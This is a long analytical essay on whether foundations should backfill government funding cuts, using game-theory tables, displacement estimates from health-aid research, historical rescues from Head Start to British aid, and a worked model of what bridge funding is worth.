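In Warr's model, each contributor treats the others' gifts as fixed. A government that plans a cut can instead try to predict whether somebody will replace the money. The economist James Buchanan described a similar problem in a 1975 essay, "The Samaritan's Dilemma". In ProMarket's account, a Samaritan gives money to someone in need, hoping he will start to work, but he takes the money and does not. He would eventually work if she stopped giving, but she would have to watch him go hungry in the meantime, so she keeps giving.

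In backfilling, the donor is the Samaritan and the official who controls the budget is the person who should change. The table uses invented numbers for a program that costs $10 million a year. The official counts the savings as a gain of 10 and the political damage from visible harm as a loss of 15. The donor counts the harm as a loss of 30 and the cost of a rescue as a loss of 10.

| Outcome | Value to the official | Value to the donor |
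|---|---|---|
| Government keeps paying | 0 | 0 |
| Government cuts, donor pays | +10 | −10 |
| Government cuts, nobody pays | 10 − 15 = −5 | −30 |

After a cut, the donor pays because losing 10 is better than losing 30. The official can foresee this and makes the cut. If the donor could convincingly promise never to pay, the official would keep the program, because cutting it would be worth −5 to the official and keeping it would be worth 0. But if the official counted the political damage as a loss of only 5, a cut without a rescue would still be worth +5 (10 − 5). The official would make the cut anyway, and the donor's refusal would only let the harm happen. So a donor who wants to use this argument needs to know how much the official minds the harm, which is very hard to tell from outside.

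Buchanan thought the Samaritan needed "strategic courage", the willingness to bear pain now for a better result later. He thought most people had become too soft for this, but that institutions could help. *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025) describes his proposal for institutions that keep personal involvement out of welfare programs. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* argues that private charities can write such rules for themselves, citing an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s. A foundation could similarly announce in advance which kinds of cuts it will never cover, so that no program officer has to turn away a particular clinic.

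A promise not to fill the gap would be hard to believe from a foundation whose purpose is to save lives. It would also have little effect if other donors could step in, and the 2025 emergency funds were set up to find such donors quickly.

In Buchanan's Samaritan example, the recipient who makes the choice also goes hungry, so hunger gives him a reason to change. A more important difference here is that when a government cuts an outbreak program, an official makes the choice but a patient in another country suffers. The official may never hear of the patient, who can do nothing to satisfy the donor.

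### How much does a gift add?

The displacement rate, *d*, is the share of each donated dollar that the government offsets by spending less than it otherwise would. A gift of size *g* therefore adds:

net addition = *g*(1 − *d*)

A rescue may also raise the chance of a later cut. If it raises that chance by *r*, and the later cut would remove public funding worth *L*, the expected result is:

*g*(1 − *d*) − *rL*

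The gift breaks even when *r* = *g*(1 − *d*) ÷ *L*. The next table assumes a $10 million gift and $50 million of later public funding at risk. All the figures are invented.

| Displacement rate | Net addition | Donor's cost per added dollar | Break-even rise in the chance of a later cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $1 | 20 percentage points |
| 0.5 | $5 million | $2 | 10 percentage points |
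| 1 | $0 | Nothing added | 0 |

Suppose the displacement rate is 0.5 and the rescue makes the later cut 5 percentage points more likely. Displacement offsets $5 million of the $10 million gift, and the higher chance of a cut creates an expected loss of another $2.5 million. The gift therefore adds $2.5 million on balance, though the donor could have spent the full $10 million elsewhere. Because only a quarter of the gift adds funding, the program would need a rating of 32 instead of the usual 8 to pass GiveWell's 2025 threshold.

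The formula assigns no value to displaced money, which understates its worth if the government spends it on another good program. It also values a dollar this year the same as a dollar later, although the earlier dollar may keep a laboratory from closing. *r* can also be negative. If the rescue made a later cut 5 percentage points less likely, the same gift would add $7.5 million.

### When the argument fails

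The argument is weak when the officials making a cut don't respond to the harm it causes. HHS canceled Moderna's vaccine award because it objected to the technology, and leaving the trial unfunded would probably not have changed its position. In foreign aid, officials do seem to respond to some emergencies, at least when the news is bad enough. The administration exempted some lifesaving work from the 2025 freeze and released health money after Ebola broke out in 2026, but it kept withholding money for other health programs despite protests from Congress.

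The argument fits pandemic prevention especially badly because the harm from a cut is usually invisible for years. If a laboratory with a 2 percent yearly chance of catching a major outbreak closes, there is a 92 percent chance (0.98⁴) that a four-year presidential term will pass without an outbreak it would have caught. A donor who lets the laboratory close to show officials the harm will most likely leave them thinking it wasn't needed. Canceling AI tests also hides the harm, because the public can't see dangers that nobody has measured.

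Patients abroad also can't vote in American elections, so any political backlash depends on Americans who care about them. Some do, and the Center for Global Development notes that foreign affairs attract about 5 percent of American charitable giving, which is more than their share of the federal budget. But about 62 percent of Americans think the country spends too much on foreign aid, although that share has fallen. A closed clinic in Uganda will probably lose a member of Congress fewer votes than a closed clinic at home.

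Some gifts make the government more likely to restore funding because they keep a program's supporters organized. A nonprofit that keeps its staff can send them to testify before Congress, and a laboratory that is still running can show legislators what it does. However, a rescued organization may also stop asking for public money. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) reports a similar effect in the other direction. When American charities receive government grants, their private donations fall, mostly because the charities do less fundraising. A donor could reduce the risk that a rescued organization stops seeking public money by also paying for advocacy, within the limits of tax law.

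The risk of further cuts also depends on how much of the lost funding donors replace. The 2025 emergency appeals replaced so little of the lost aid that voters could still see plenty of harm. But donors favored lifesaving programs, which are often the ones whose closure would draw the worst publicity, so even a small amount of private funding might prevent a fairly large share of the political backlash. A single donor could replace CAISI's entire budget, which would make it easier for officials to point to private evaluators and say the government no longer needs its own.

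### Is it wrong to use harm as leverage?

Many people will find the argument repellent whatever the numbers are. A donor who could treat a malnourished child, but declines so that the child's suffering will embarrass an official, is using the child as a tool. The child never agreed to this and may die before Congress votes. Buchanan's word "courage" also fits poorly, because his Samaritan at least suffers from seeing someone starve, while a foundation that withholds a grant bears very little of the harm.

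The usual reply is that no foundation can pay for every canceled program, so donors have to choose anyway, and each grant leaves somebody else without help. If a donor turns down one clinic and saves as many children at another, it is hard to say that the donor has treated the children at the first clinic worse than any other group it didn't fund.

This reply works for a donor who declines because the money would do more good elsewhere. One such case is displacement, where the government would withdraw a dollar for every dollar given, so the gift would help no additional patients. The reply doesn't work as well for a donor whose plan depends on the harm happening. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the donor would be pleased if another foundation saved the clinic. The second donor would not be, because the rescue would spoil the plan.

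Someone who judges choices only by their results might still accept the second donor's reasoning, but much would depend on what happens to the withheld money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $3 million would save 900 lives at a canceled program or 800 at the donor's next-best option. Refusing to fund the canceled program might also help persuade Congress to restore a larger one that would save 20,000 lives. If the donor spends the money on the next-best option, 100 fewer lives are saved, and the refusal has to raise the chance of restoration by half a percentage point (100 ÷ 20,000) to make up for them. If the donor keeps the money in the bank, 900 fewer lives are saved, and the refusal has to raise the chance by 4.5 points.

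Either figure would be very hard to verify, whereas the deaths from canceling the program are fairly predictable. This gives donors a strong reason not to withhold urgent treatment for political effect, even if they accept such leverage in principle, but a weaker reason to rescue programs whose closure would cause inconvenience rather than deaths.

Donors can also keep up political pressure while they help. Charles Kenny, writing for the Center for Global Development, urges foundations to save some of the most effective services, say publicly that they cannot replace the government, and pay for surveys that track the damage from the cuts. The surveys matter most politically, because officials can't easily claim that a cut did no harm when someone has counted the deaths in places donors did not reach.

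## Have past rescues excused further cuts?

Donors have stepped in after government cuts before, so we can check the argument against past cases. A case would clearly support it if the rescue was large enough to hide most of the damage and officials then made a further cut that they would not have made without the rescue. The table lists four fairly well-documented rescues.

| Rescue | Private money | Share of the gap | What the government did next |
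|---|---|---|---|
| Head Start centers, October 2013 | Loan of up to $10 million | Enough to reopen the closed centers | Reopened ten days later; raised Head Start's budget in January 2014 |
| US dues to the UN climate secretariat, 2018 and 2019 | $4.5 million, then $5.5 million | 60 percent in 2018 | Paid its 2024 dues; announced in January 2026 that it would leave the climate convention |
| She Decides, for family planning abroad, 2017 | About $80 million, plus more than $110 million from other governments | About 13 percent, or 32 percent with the governments | Extended the restrictions in 2017, lifted them in 2021, restored them in 2025 |
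| British health aid, 2021 | £93.5 million | About 2 percent | Kept the cut; announced a deeper one in 2025 |

### A loan to Head Start

Head Start is the federal preschool program for children from poor families. The government shut down on October 1, 2013, the day 23 centers with nearly 19,000 children were expecting federal money, as Samuels (2013) reported in *End of Shutdown Leaves Head Start Providers Relieved, But With Questions*. Many stayed open on state or local funds. But seven programs in six states had closed by the end of the first week, leaving 7,195 children without a class, according to the National Head Start Association's *Philanthropists Keep Head Start Open During Government Shutdown*. Laura and John Arnold, who run a philanthropy in Houston, then offered the association up to $10 million.

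The money was an interest-free loan that a program had to repay only if the government later provided enough to run the program for a full 52 weeks. If Congress provided that much, the Arnolds would get their money back and the government would save nothing.

The loan worked quickly. One provider in Talladega, Alabama, reopened its six centers after six days with all 770 children still enrolled. But when the shutdown ended, staff in Tallahassee who had missed five days of work before the loan arrived still didn't know whether they would be paid for those days.

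The donors and their admirers both worried about the precedent. In *DeLauro Applauds Temporary Reprieve for Head Start Centers* (2013), Representative Rosa DeLauro, a Connecticut Democrat, welcomed the gift but warned against relying on generous donors. The Arnolds said that private dollars "cannot in the long term replace government commitments" (East Idaho News, *Philanthropists Pledge $10 Million To Re-Open Head Start Programs During Shutdown*, 2013).

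Congress did not treat the rescue as a reason to cut Head Start. In January 2014 it gave the program about $8.6 billion, roughly $1 billion more than the year before, when across-the-board cuts had shrunk it. But this is weak evidence that rescues don't encourage cuts. The shutdown came from a fight over the health care law, so few members of Congress had been trying to end Head Start, and the Arnolds' money was needed for less than two weeks.

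### Paying the climate dues

In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 accord on limiting global warming. The UN's climate secretariat, which supports the international negotiations, stood to lose roughly $15 million. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, promised in *Mike Bloomberg doubles down to ensure America will fulfill the Paris Agreement* to work with others to replace that money.

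Nine months later, in March 2018, Congress gave the secretariat $3 million, down from about $7.5 million a year. Bloomberg paid the missing $4.5 million and said he would pay again in 2019 if the government still fell short, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Michael R. Bloomberg provides funding for UN Climate Change Secretariat*. In *Bloomberg Philanthropies Supports Global Climate Action*, the secretariat confirmed a further $5.5 million.

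Of the four cases, this one looks most like the Samaritan's dilemma. Bloomberg promised to fill the gap before Congress had decided how large it would be. Congress then cut the contribution by 60 percent, and Bloomberg paid exactly the difference. If Congress made the whole cut because of the promise, the displacement rate was 1 and Bloomberg's $4.5 million did not increase total funding.

A simpler explanation is that the administration wanted the cuts regardless of Bloomberg's offer. It had proposed steep cuts to international climate programs before he promised anything, and it wanted to stop paying the secretariat altogether. Congress still gave $3 million, knowing that Bloomberg had offered to cover the bill. It might have given more without the offer, but nothing in this sequence of events shows that.

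The private payments also did not become permanent. By January 2025 the United States had paid its €7.2 million contribution for 2024 and cleared €3.4 million of arrears from 2010 to 2023, according to StratNews Global's *Bloomberg Philanthropy To Cover US Climate Dues After Paris Exit*. That month Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, and Bloomberg and other climate funders again promised to cover the dues.

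A year later the administration announced that the country would also leave the underlying climate convention. The same order covered 65 other international organizations, so the administration evidently didn't need a willing donor to leave an organization, though a skeptic could say that Bloomberg's second promise made leaving the convention easier.

### Two rescues that were too small to hide the damage

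In November 2020 the British government announced that it would lower foreign aid from 0.7 to 0.5 percent of national income because of the cost of the pandemic. The expected cut was about £4.5 billion. On July 11, 2021, a group of foundations including Gates, Open Society and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF) pledged emergency money for projects to provide family planning and fight preventable diseases, as Prentis (2021) reported in *Bill Gates among philanthropists pledging £93.5m to offset UK foreign aid cuts*. Alliance magazine reported that the foundations saw this as an "exceptional stop-gap role" and estimated that the gap would have affected 80 million people.

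Two days later, the House of Commons voted for the aid cut by a majority of 35 (Leung, 2021, *Donors step in to cover cuts to overseas aid*). The timing is awkward for the donors because members of Parliament who were uneasy about the cut had just learned that private money would save some of the affected projects. If 18 supporters had switched sides, the government would have lost.

Still, the gift seems unlikely to have decided the vote. Global Citizen, an antipoverty campaign group, pointed out that it was worth only about 2 percent of the cut. According to Sharma in Eastern Eye, the UN's family planning agency alone expected to lose about £130 million of British money, more than the entire rescue. A member who looked into the matter would have found plenty of damage left. Uniting to Combat Neglected Tropical Diseases (2021), a group whose programs were among those at risk, welcomed the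 pledge but said it covered only some of the loss.

The British case is more useful as a warning about bridge funding. The foundations were covering a gap that ministers described as temporary, but the government set no date for restoring the 0.7 percent target and would do so only when the public finances met two tests. Britain never returned to 0.7 percent, and in February 2025 a Labour government announced that aid would fall to 0.3 percent by 2027 to pay for defense. A different party made that decision four years later for a different reason, so the foundations can hardly be blamed for it. But any donor who expected public money to replace the bridge funding was disappointed.

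In January 2017 Trump restored the policy that critics call the global gag rule, which denies American family planning money to foreign organizations that perform or promote abortion. The Dutch government responded by starting a fund, She Decides, for the organizations that would lose funding. At a conference in Brussels that March, governments and private donors promised about $190 million toward an estimated gap of $600 million, according to Devpolicy's *She Decides* (2017).

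Devex's *Anti-global gag rule fund reaches $190M* reported that more than $110 million of this came from governments, some of which had already announced their contributions. The largest private gifts were $50 million from an anonymous donor, $20 million from the Gates Foundation and $10 million from the investor Chris Hohn, who founded CIFF. CIFF (2017) said the total was still not enough.

In May 2017 the administration extended the policy from family planning to nearly all American global health aid. Trump had ordered officials to plan the extension in January, before the conference, so it isn't good evidence that the rescue made further restrictions easier. Every Republican president since Ronald Reagan has imposed or restored the policy, and every Democratic president since Bill Clinton has lifted it. The president's party predicts the decision so well that donors can have little influence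 on it either way.

Displacement also works differently here because the rule decides which organizations may receive the money, and the government can give the same amount to others that accept its terms. So a donor who supports the excluded clinics doesn't save the Treasury anything. The same would be true of a donor who paid for the public AI tests that CAISI no longer publishes.

### When Reagan expected donors to step in

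The cuts of the early 1980s are a bigger test, because the officials who made them openly said that donors would respond. President Reagan believed that government programs had discouraged volunteering and giving. His administration used this theory, that public spending crowds out private giving, as a reason to spend less, and expected private generosity to return once the programs shrank. One aide said charities could "pick up the slack", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *These Aren't Ronald Reagan's Budget Cuts* (2017).

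Lester Salamon and Alan Abramson (1981), researchers at the Urban Institute, examined whether private giving could replace the lost federal funding. In 1980, nonprofits received $40.4 billion from the federal government and $25.5 billion from private donors. Salamon and Abramson estimated that the administration's proposals would take $33 billion from nonprofits over fiscal years 1982 to 1985, or about $8 billion a year, roughly a third of what donors had been giving. Giving would have had to grow three to four times faster than in previous decades to keep nonprofits' services at the 1980 level.

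The total cut to government spending in the nonprofits' fields was much larger, at $115 billion. That was about $29 billion a year, more than all private giving in 1980. Nonprofits would therefore lose money just as more people needed their help. The Urban Institute had a stake in the answer, since its own federal grants fell from $10.5 million to $3.6 million, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The Heritage Foundation's *Voluntarism and the Reagan Economic Program*, a paper from the other side of the debate, also addressed whether donors could fill the gap.

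Congress softened the cuts but approved many of them. Adjusted for inflation, federal support for nonprofits outside Medicare and Medicaid soon fell by about a quarter and did not recover until the late 1990s (Salamon 2012, *The Resilient Sector*). Nonprofits as a group eventually made up the loss, but mainly by charging for their services (Salamon 1986, *Government and the Voluntary Sector in an Era of Retrenchment*).

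Fees can keep a nonprofit open while it stops serving people who can't pay. Fees did little for organizations whose clients were all poor, such as legal aid offices. Over a quarter of those offices had closed by 1983, while the number of people who qualified for their help grew by 14.5 percent, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *For Nonprofits, Trump's Cuts Echo Reagan Era, but With Striking Differences* (2025).

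Defenders of Reagan's approach have a reasonable point that private giving grew. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Reagan's Policies Bolstered Philanthropy Despite Protests From Nonprofit Officials* notes that people began to create new foundations again in the 1980s and that corporate giving reached a record share of profits. This is compatible with Salamon's results, because giving can grow quickly from a small base and still replace only a little of what government withdrew.

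Officials in this period used philanthropy to justify the cuts, even though it never came close to replacing the money. Foundations would not have removed that justification by refusing to help, because the administration was relying on a prediction about donors in general. Refusing would also have left more people without services.

Congress's later decisions don't fit the argument very well either. Abramson told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that lawmakers went along with many of the cuts for a year or two. The administration kept asking for more, but Congress stopped agreeing, and the funding leveled off. If the survival of so many nonprofits had persuaded lawmakers that public money was unnecessary, the cuts should have continued. But the rescue was so incomplete that voters could still see the harm, which may be why Congress stopped cutting.

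### Do officials still point to donors?

The clearest recent example is Trump's 2017 budget outline, which proposed ending $35 million for an affordable housing program on the grounds that the money was "duplicative of efforts funded by philanthropy" and other private investment. Officials named existing donors as a reason to cut a particular program, which is almost exactly the third step of the argument. However, the White House may have chosen the cut first and looked for reasons later.

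The same budget outline led to a rush of gifts to Meals on Wheels, which delivers food to elderly people at home. After a reporter asked the budget director about its federal funding, the national office received 50 times its usual daily donations. The historian Benjamin Soskis pointed out in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that people could take this as a sign either that the public wanted the program to have federal support or that charity could manage without it.

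The second Trump administration has talked about donors very differently from Reagan's. In March 2025, scholars of philanthropy told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the administration had not presented private giving as an alternative to the programs it was cutting. The Center on Nonprofits, Philanthropy, and Social Enterprise, Abramson's center at George Mason University, later noted that the administration had openly criticized foundations and threatened some nonprofits' tax exemptions. The administration's main public arguments for cutting global health aid have been that the aid is wasteful, that it creates dependence and that other countries should pay their fair share.

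Public statements are a poor measure of how officials decide. An administration that distrusts foundations has an obvious reason not to praise them as a substitute for government, and an official who stops funding a laboratory because it has a private funder doesn't have to say so publicly.

### What happens to a government's own budget

Statistics can reveal effects that officials never mention. Most of the relevant research is about foreign aid for health, where the worry is that a poor country's finance ministry will move its own money out of health when donors pay for clinics.

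In the best-known study, *Public financing of health in developing countries* (2010), Lu, Schneider and colleagues calculated how much governments in 111 countries spent on health from their own resources each year from 1995 to 2006. They did this by subtracting the health aid donors gave each government from its total health spending. They then estimated how governments' own spending varied with aid, controlling for national income, the size of the government, HIV rates, debt relief and the previous year's health spending.

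For each dollar of aid to a government, its own health spending was 43 to 46 cents lower, depending on whether they used data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or from WHO. That is only the immediate effect. Health budgets change slowly, so a cut this year also tends to lower next year's budget. The standard way to estimate the eventual effect is:

eventual effect = immediate effect ÷ (1 − share of a change that carries over to the next year)

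The published results imply that about 60 percent carries over, so 46 cents becomes about $1.15 (0.46 ÷ (1 − 0.6)), close to the study's figure of $1.14. The estimates therefore range from 43 cents to $1.14. If each dollar of aid displaced 43 cents, donors would have to give about $1.75 to raise health spending by $1. If it displaced $1.14, the country would end up spending less on health than if it had received no aid.

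By contrast, each dollar of aid to nongovernmental organizations was associated with 58 cents to $1.72 of extra government spending on health. This result is at least as relevant to backfilling, because foundations mostly fund nonprofits, universities and laboratories. But Lu and colleagues could not explain why the two rose together. Perhaps nonprofits lobby for public money or build clinics that the government then has to staff, or they prefer to work in countries whose governments already prioritize health.

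### The dispute over the estimates

The data were poor. More than a third of the WHO figures and a quarter of the IMF figures were missing, so Lu and colleagues had to estimate them, and the two sets of reported figures often disagreed. In May 2012, two Stanford researchers, Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid, argued that a few unusual observations had produced the result. They retracted their essay the next month, explaining in *Retraction* (2012) that they had mistakenly reported the wrong statistical model and that the right one gave much the same answer as the original study.

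The economist David Roodman made a more lasting criticism in the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012). He accepted that the association might be real but doubted that aid caused it. Donors may give more health aid to countries because their governments spend little on health. Lu and colleagues had used a statistical method designed to remove this kind of reverse causation. The method includes a test of whether its assumptions hold, but the test becomes unreliable if researchers use too many variables. When Roodman reduced the number, the analysis began to fail the test.

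Another economist, Nicolas Van de Sijpe, objected to the subtraction because some aid that donors record as going to a government never passes through its budget. If a donor pays a contractor $1 million directly, the government's reported spending doesn't change, so subtracting the $1 million makes it look as though the government cut its own spending by that amount. In *The fungibility of health aid*, Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon agreed that the distinction mattered. They added 23 countries and four years of data, used two methods that allow for this error, and still found substantial displacement.

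Other estimates vary a good deal. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, cite an earlier study by Farag and colleagues that put displacement in low-income countries at only 14 cents per dollar. They also found that some countries in Lu's data spent more of their own money on health as aid rose. In 2026, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* again linked aid that passes through a government's budget to lower health spending from the government's own resources. Some displacement seems to be common when donors pay governments, but its average size is still uncertain.

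Donors can try to keep their money from displacing government funding by requiring the government to contribute. One donor interviewed for *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal* described asking the government for at least 25 percent of the total. But officials in Senegal disagreed about whether displacement still happened. A ministry can meet its required share for one program by taking money from another.

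### When the outside money leaves

A bridge funder also needs to know what a government does after the outside money stops. Lu and colleagues assumed that a fall in aid has the reverse effect of a rise, so a government would restore the money it had cut. They warned that this assumption might be wrong, and three years later Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, wrote that it was still unknown whether the assumption held.

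Dieleman and Hanlon (2014), in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure*, estimated the effects of rises and falls in aid separately. They found that governments cut their own health spending when aid rose, but found no statistically clear evidence that governments replaced the aid when it fell. The uncertainty range for replacement, −0.67 to 1.17, includes both no replacement and full replacement. They also estimated that irregular aid payments reduced total government health spending by $96.9 billion between 1995 and 2010, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than $200 billion.

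If donations do lead governments to cut their own spending, a temporary gift can cause a lasting loss of public funding. A finance ministry that moves $4 million out of a laboratory's budget when a donor arrives may not move it back when the donor leaves. This risk is greatest where the government still pays for part of the program.

All of these studies are about foreign donors and the budgets of poorer countries, so they may be a bad guide to the US Congress. Batniji and Bendavid cite American research showing that state and local governments diverted between 10 and 75 cents of each dollar they received from a higher level of government, whatever the money was for. Private gifts are different again, because a foundation can pay a laboratory without any money reaching the government. Heutel's study of American charities tested the effect of private gifts directly, but its estimates were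 too imprecise to be conclusive.

### How little four cases can rule out

The history doesn't show that rescues usually lead to further cuts, but it includes far too few cases to show that they are safe. If a rescue caused a later cut one time in ten, there would still be a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of seeing no such cut after four rescues. In the invented example of a $10 million gift with a displacement rate of 0.5, a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of a later cut was enough to cancel the gift's whole value. A risk large enough to make a rescue pointless could therefore easily fail to appear in four cases, even if all four were clear, and the climate case is not clear.

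Donors also chose which cuts to cover, and their choices could bias the results in either direction. The Arnolds picked preschool classes that had wide public support and were likely to get their federal money soon, which makes rescues look safer than they are. Bloomberg and the She Decides donors responded to policies that bitterly divide the two American parties. In such cases a hostile government will probably cut again whatever donors do, so these examples overstate the risk of rescues.

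None of the four rescues involved outbreak surveillance or AI testing. The differences matter because Head Start, unlike a disease laboratory in eastern Congo, has parents in every state who will complain if a center closes. The climate dues are probably the closest match for CAISI, because in both cases one donor could cover the sum and the main obstacle is what the administration wants.

The 2025 cuts are a closer comparison. The government restored funding for five of the six malaria campaigns that GiveWell had helped prepare, and Congress rejected most of the proposed global health cuts while private donors were paying for some of the canceled work. Neither outcome fits the claim that a rescue makes officials give up on a program. But donors had replaced so little of the total that Congress could reasonably ignore them.

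Researchers could learn more from the canceled USAID projects. Project Resource Optimization ranked them and found donors for about 80. Researchers could compare the projects that barely made its list with those that narrowly missed it, and check which ones the State Department later agreed to fund again. Comparing the rescued projects with all the others would be misleading, because the highest-ranked projects may also be the ones officials most want to restart.

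## How should a donor decide which cuts to backfill?

There have been too few past rescues for donors to judge how risky the next one would be, and most canceled programs needed funding before better evidence could be gathered. Funders have had to choose a policy without that evidence, and they have chosen quite different ones.

### What funders and their critics recommend

Almost nobody in philanthropy proposes to replace everything the government cut. Rob Nabors, who directs the Gates Foundation's North American work, said in March 2025 that no foundation or group of foundations could supply the money, staff, expertise and leadership that the United States had provided. *Bill Gates reportedly warned Trump his foundation won't be able to fund* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported his statement and one from Flemming Konradsen of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, one of the world's richest charities, who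 said, "We don't have plans of stepping in, of filling gaps." Jesse Lecy, who studies nonprofits at Arizona State University, explained the general limit by comparing foundations to venture capital, because they can afford to test a new approach but not to sustain it at full scale.

Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, took the same position a year later. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates CEO* (2026), he said that "our role has never been to be a gap filler" and that he wanted the foundation to be a steady funder that helps countries become self-reliant. That position makes sense for USAID as a whole, but it doesn't justify refusing a small program that a foundation can easily afford. The foundation's own $39 million for the canceled health surveys filled a gap of this kind.

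Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development accepts the same limit but would do more within it. He wants foundations to publish what they have jointly given to fill the gaps and what they expect to give, which would show officials how little it is. They should also save services with strong evidence behind them, in education as well as medicine, and pay for advocacy with sympathetic legislators. Kenny's argument is only partly about money. He thinks governments have a legitimacy and a collective responsibility that private donors can't supply. (He also discloses that the center's donors pay for much of his work on the cuts.)

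Nearly every major donor now adds that philanthropy can't replace government. The historian Benjamin Soskis argues in Stanford Social Innovation Review that this disclaimer can provide "a cover for inaction". He wants donors to worry less about encouraging cuts, fund the gaps boldly, and publicize the painful choices they have to make, so that the public learns what the programs did. Soskis and Kenny both rely on publicity, and a donor could easily follow both by announcing in the same statement what a grant saves and what will still close.

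Project Resource Optimization (PRO) and GiveWell rescue only the programs that score best. PRO began with 22,700 USAID projects worth $35.5 billion, according to the Center for Global Development. PRO narrowed the list to about 600 by location and type of work, then to the 80 or so it offered donors. It also looked for unfinished research. Rosenbaum gave the example of a $1.5 million study that needs only its last $200,000. Without that money, the earlier spending would produce nothing.

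This approach does a lot of measurable good with limited money. But PRO initially excluded supply chains and administrative support, although other programs depend on them. Other programs also depend on laboratory networks, so donors who rank projects one at a time will tend to undervalue these networks.

Other funders would rather build something new. Martin, Nene and colleagues (2025) interviewed several of them for the consulting group Bridgespan's *The Power of Collaboration at a Time of Volatility in Global Health*. Kara Weiss of the CRI Foundation said it was time to turn from "what we can save" to "what comes next". Yasmin Madan of Co-Impact, which pools money from many donors, wanted philanthropy to help governments budget for basic supplies such as contraceptives rather than replace the aid for them. In *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, three people who fund and support grassroots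 groups called for large, unrestricted, multiyear grants to local organizations.

*Federal Public Health Funding May Soon Evaporate. Here's How Philanthropy Should Prepare* (2025) makes a similar proposal for the United States. The article, written for The Chronicle of Philanthropy by the director of New York City's Preparedness & Recovery Institute, calls for a permanent council in every state and major city, where foundations, officials, businesses and nonprofits would plan for emergencies and manage a shared fund. These ideas are a better long-term answer than a series of rescues, but they are slow. A council that takes two years to set up can't help a laboratory that will lose its technicians in three months.

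In *Nonprofits filling gap left by federal cuts isn't answer* (2025), Sophia Shaw, a former head of the Chicago Botanic Garden, argues that the government should remain responsible for public services. She says even a complete rescue would be a "hollow victory", because scientists, teachers and nurses would then answer to private funders instead of voters. She doesn't want nonprofits to stop helping, but she wants citizens to defend the public agencies. Her argument is persuasive against permanently replacing a domestic service, but much less so against one year of bridge funding before the government takes the program back.

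### Five tests

Much of this disagreement depends on facts about the particular program. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises donors, published questions to help them respond to the aid cuts. The tests below draw on those questions and also consider displacement and opportunity cost.

- Would the capacity be lost for good? Staff matter most here. The groups that ran malaria campaigns told GiveWell that without immediate money they would lose key people, which would make it harder even to find out later what the campaigns needed. Equipment can go too. Groups with terminated awards had to tell the US government what would happen to their assets, and a new grant let them keep those assets for the same campaign, according to GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps in Guinea, Mali, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo* (2025).
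- Can private money lawfully and practically buy it? Rethink Priorities describes a program that has the money to deliver malaria drugs but can't use them because they belong to the US government. This test is often the quickest to apply, and a program that fails it needs some other kind of help.
- Is another payer likely? Alex Bowles, a GiveWell researcher, described a "substantial risk" of filling gaps that another funder would have filled. In GiveWell's *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid*, he explained that GiveWell checked with other funders and with the organizations doing the work. PRO did the same, and some organizations told it to skip projects that were about to restart.
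- How much public money would the gift displace, now and later?
- Does the program still beat the donor's next best grant after allowing for displacement?

A very good program can meet a donor's threshold even if displacement is fairly high. In May 2025, GiveWell considered funding a malaria campaign in Cameroon that it rated at 25 times its benchmark, when its threshold for such grants was 10 times. The grant would have met the threshold even if the government had offset 60 percent of it (25 × 0.4 = 10). But the rating was uncertain, and at 13 times, the low end of GiveWell's range, the grant would have met the threshold only if displacement stayed below about 23 percent.

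Donors also have to apply the tests quickly. GiveWell decided on some grants for malaria supplies within a week instead of its usual months. Unlock Aid, an advocacy group whose bridge fund raised about $2 million for organizations hit by the freeze, lists "speed over perfection" among its lessons in *How We Built a $2+ Million Bridge Fund When Washington Froze Aid*. Moving quickly did not attract large donors, though, and the fund closed in April 2025.

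Rethink Priorities expected donors to need 12 to 18 months to see which funding gaps would last. Waiting that long is useful only if the program survives, so the main reason to consider bridge funding is to keep it running in the meantime.

### What is a bridge worth?

A one-year bridge grant pays for a year's work, can save the cost of rebuilding, and may change the chance that public money returns. The following example uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars, for a laboratory network. A benefit of $1 million means as much good as the donor's next best grant would do with $1 million.

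| Input | Invented amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of the bridge for one year | $6 million |
| Value of the year's work | $2 million |
| Cost of rebuilding after a lapse | $12 million |
| Chance that public money returns without the bridge | 40% |
| Chance that public money returns with the bridge | 50% |
| Value of a restored program, after its running costs | $20 million |

The value of the bridge is:

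year's work + (chance of return without the bridge × rebuilding cost) + (change in the chance × value of a restored program) − cost of the bridge

2 + (0.4 × 12) + (0.1 × 20) − 6 = +$2.8 million

Bridge funding saves the cost of rebuilding the network only in the 40 percent of cases where the government would have come back and rebuilt it anyway. A high rebuilding cost is therefore a good reason for bridge funding only if public money has a reasonable chance of returning.

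| Change to the example | Value of the bridge |
|---|---|
| No change | +$2.8 million |
| Public money is unlikely to return: 5% without the bridge, 10% with it | −$2.4 million |
| Rebuilding costs only $4 million | −$0.4 million |
| The bridge lowers the chance of return, from 40% to 30% | −$1.2 million |
| The bridge has to last two years | −$1.2 million |
| If public money returns, it does so after six months, and the donor gets the unspent half back | +$4.3 million |

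The chance that the government restores funding matters most in this example. If it were 100 percent with or without the bridge, the bridge would be worth $8 million. This is consistent with the test about other payers because the timing of their funding matters. A donor shouldn't pay if government funding will resume before the technicians leave, but a bridge is most useful if funding will resume six months after they would otherwise have left.

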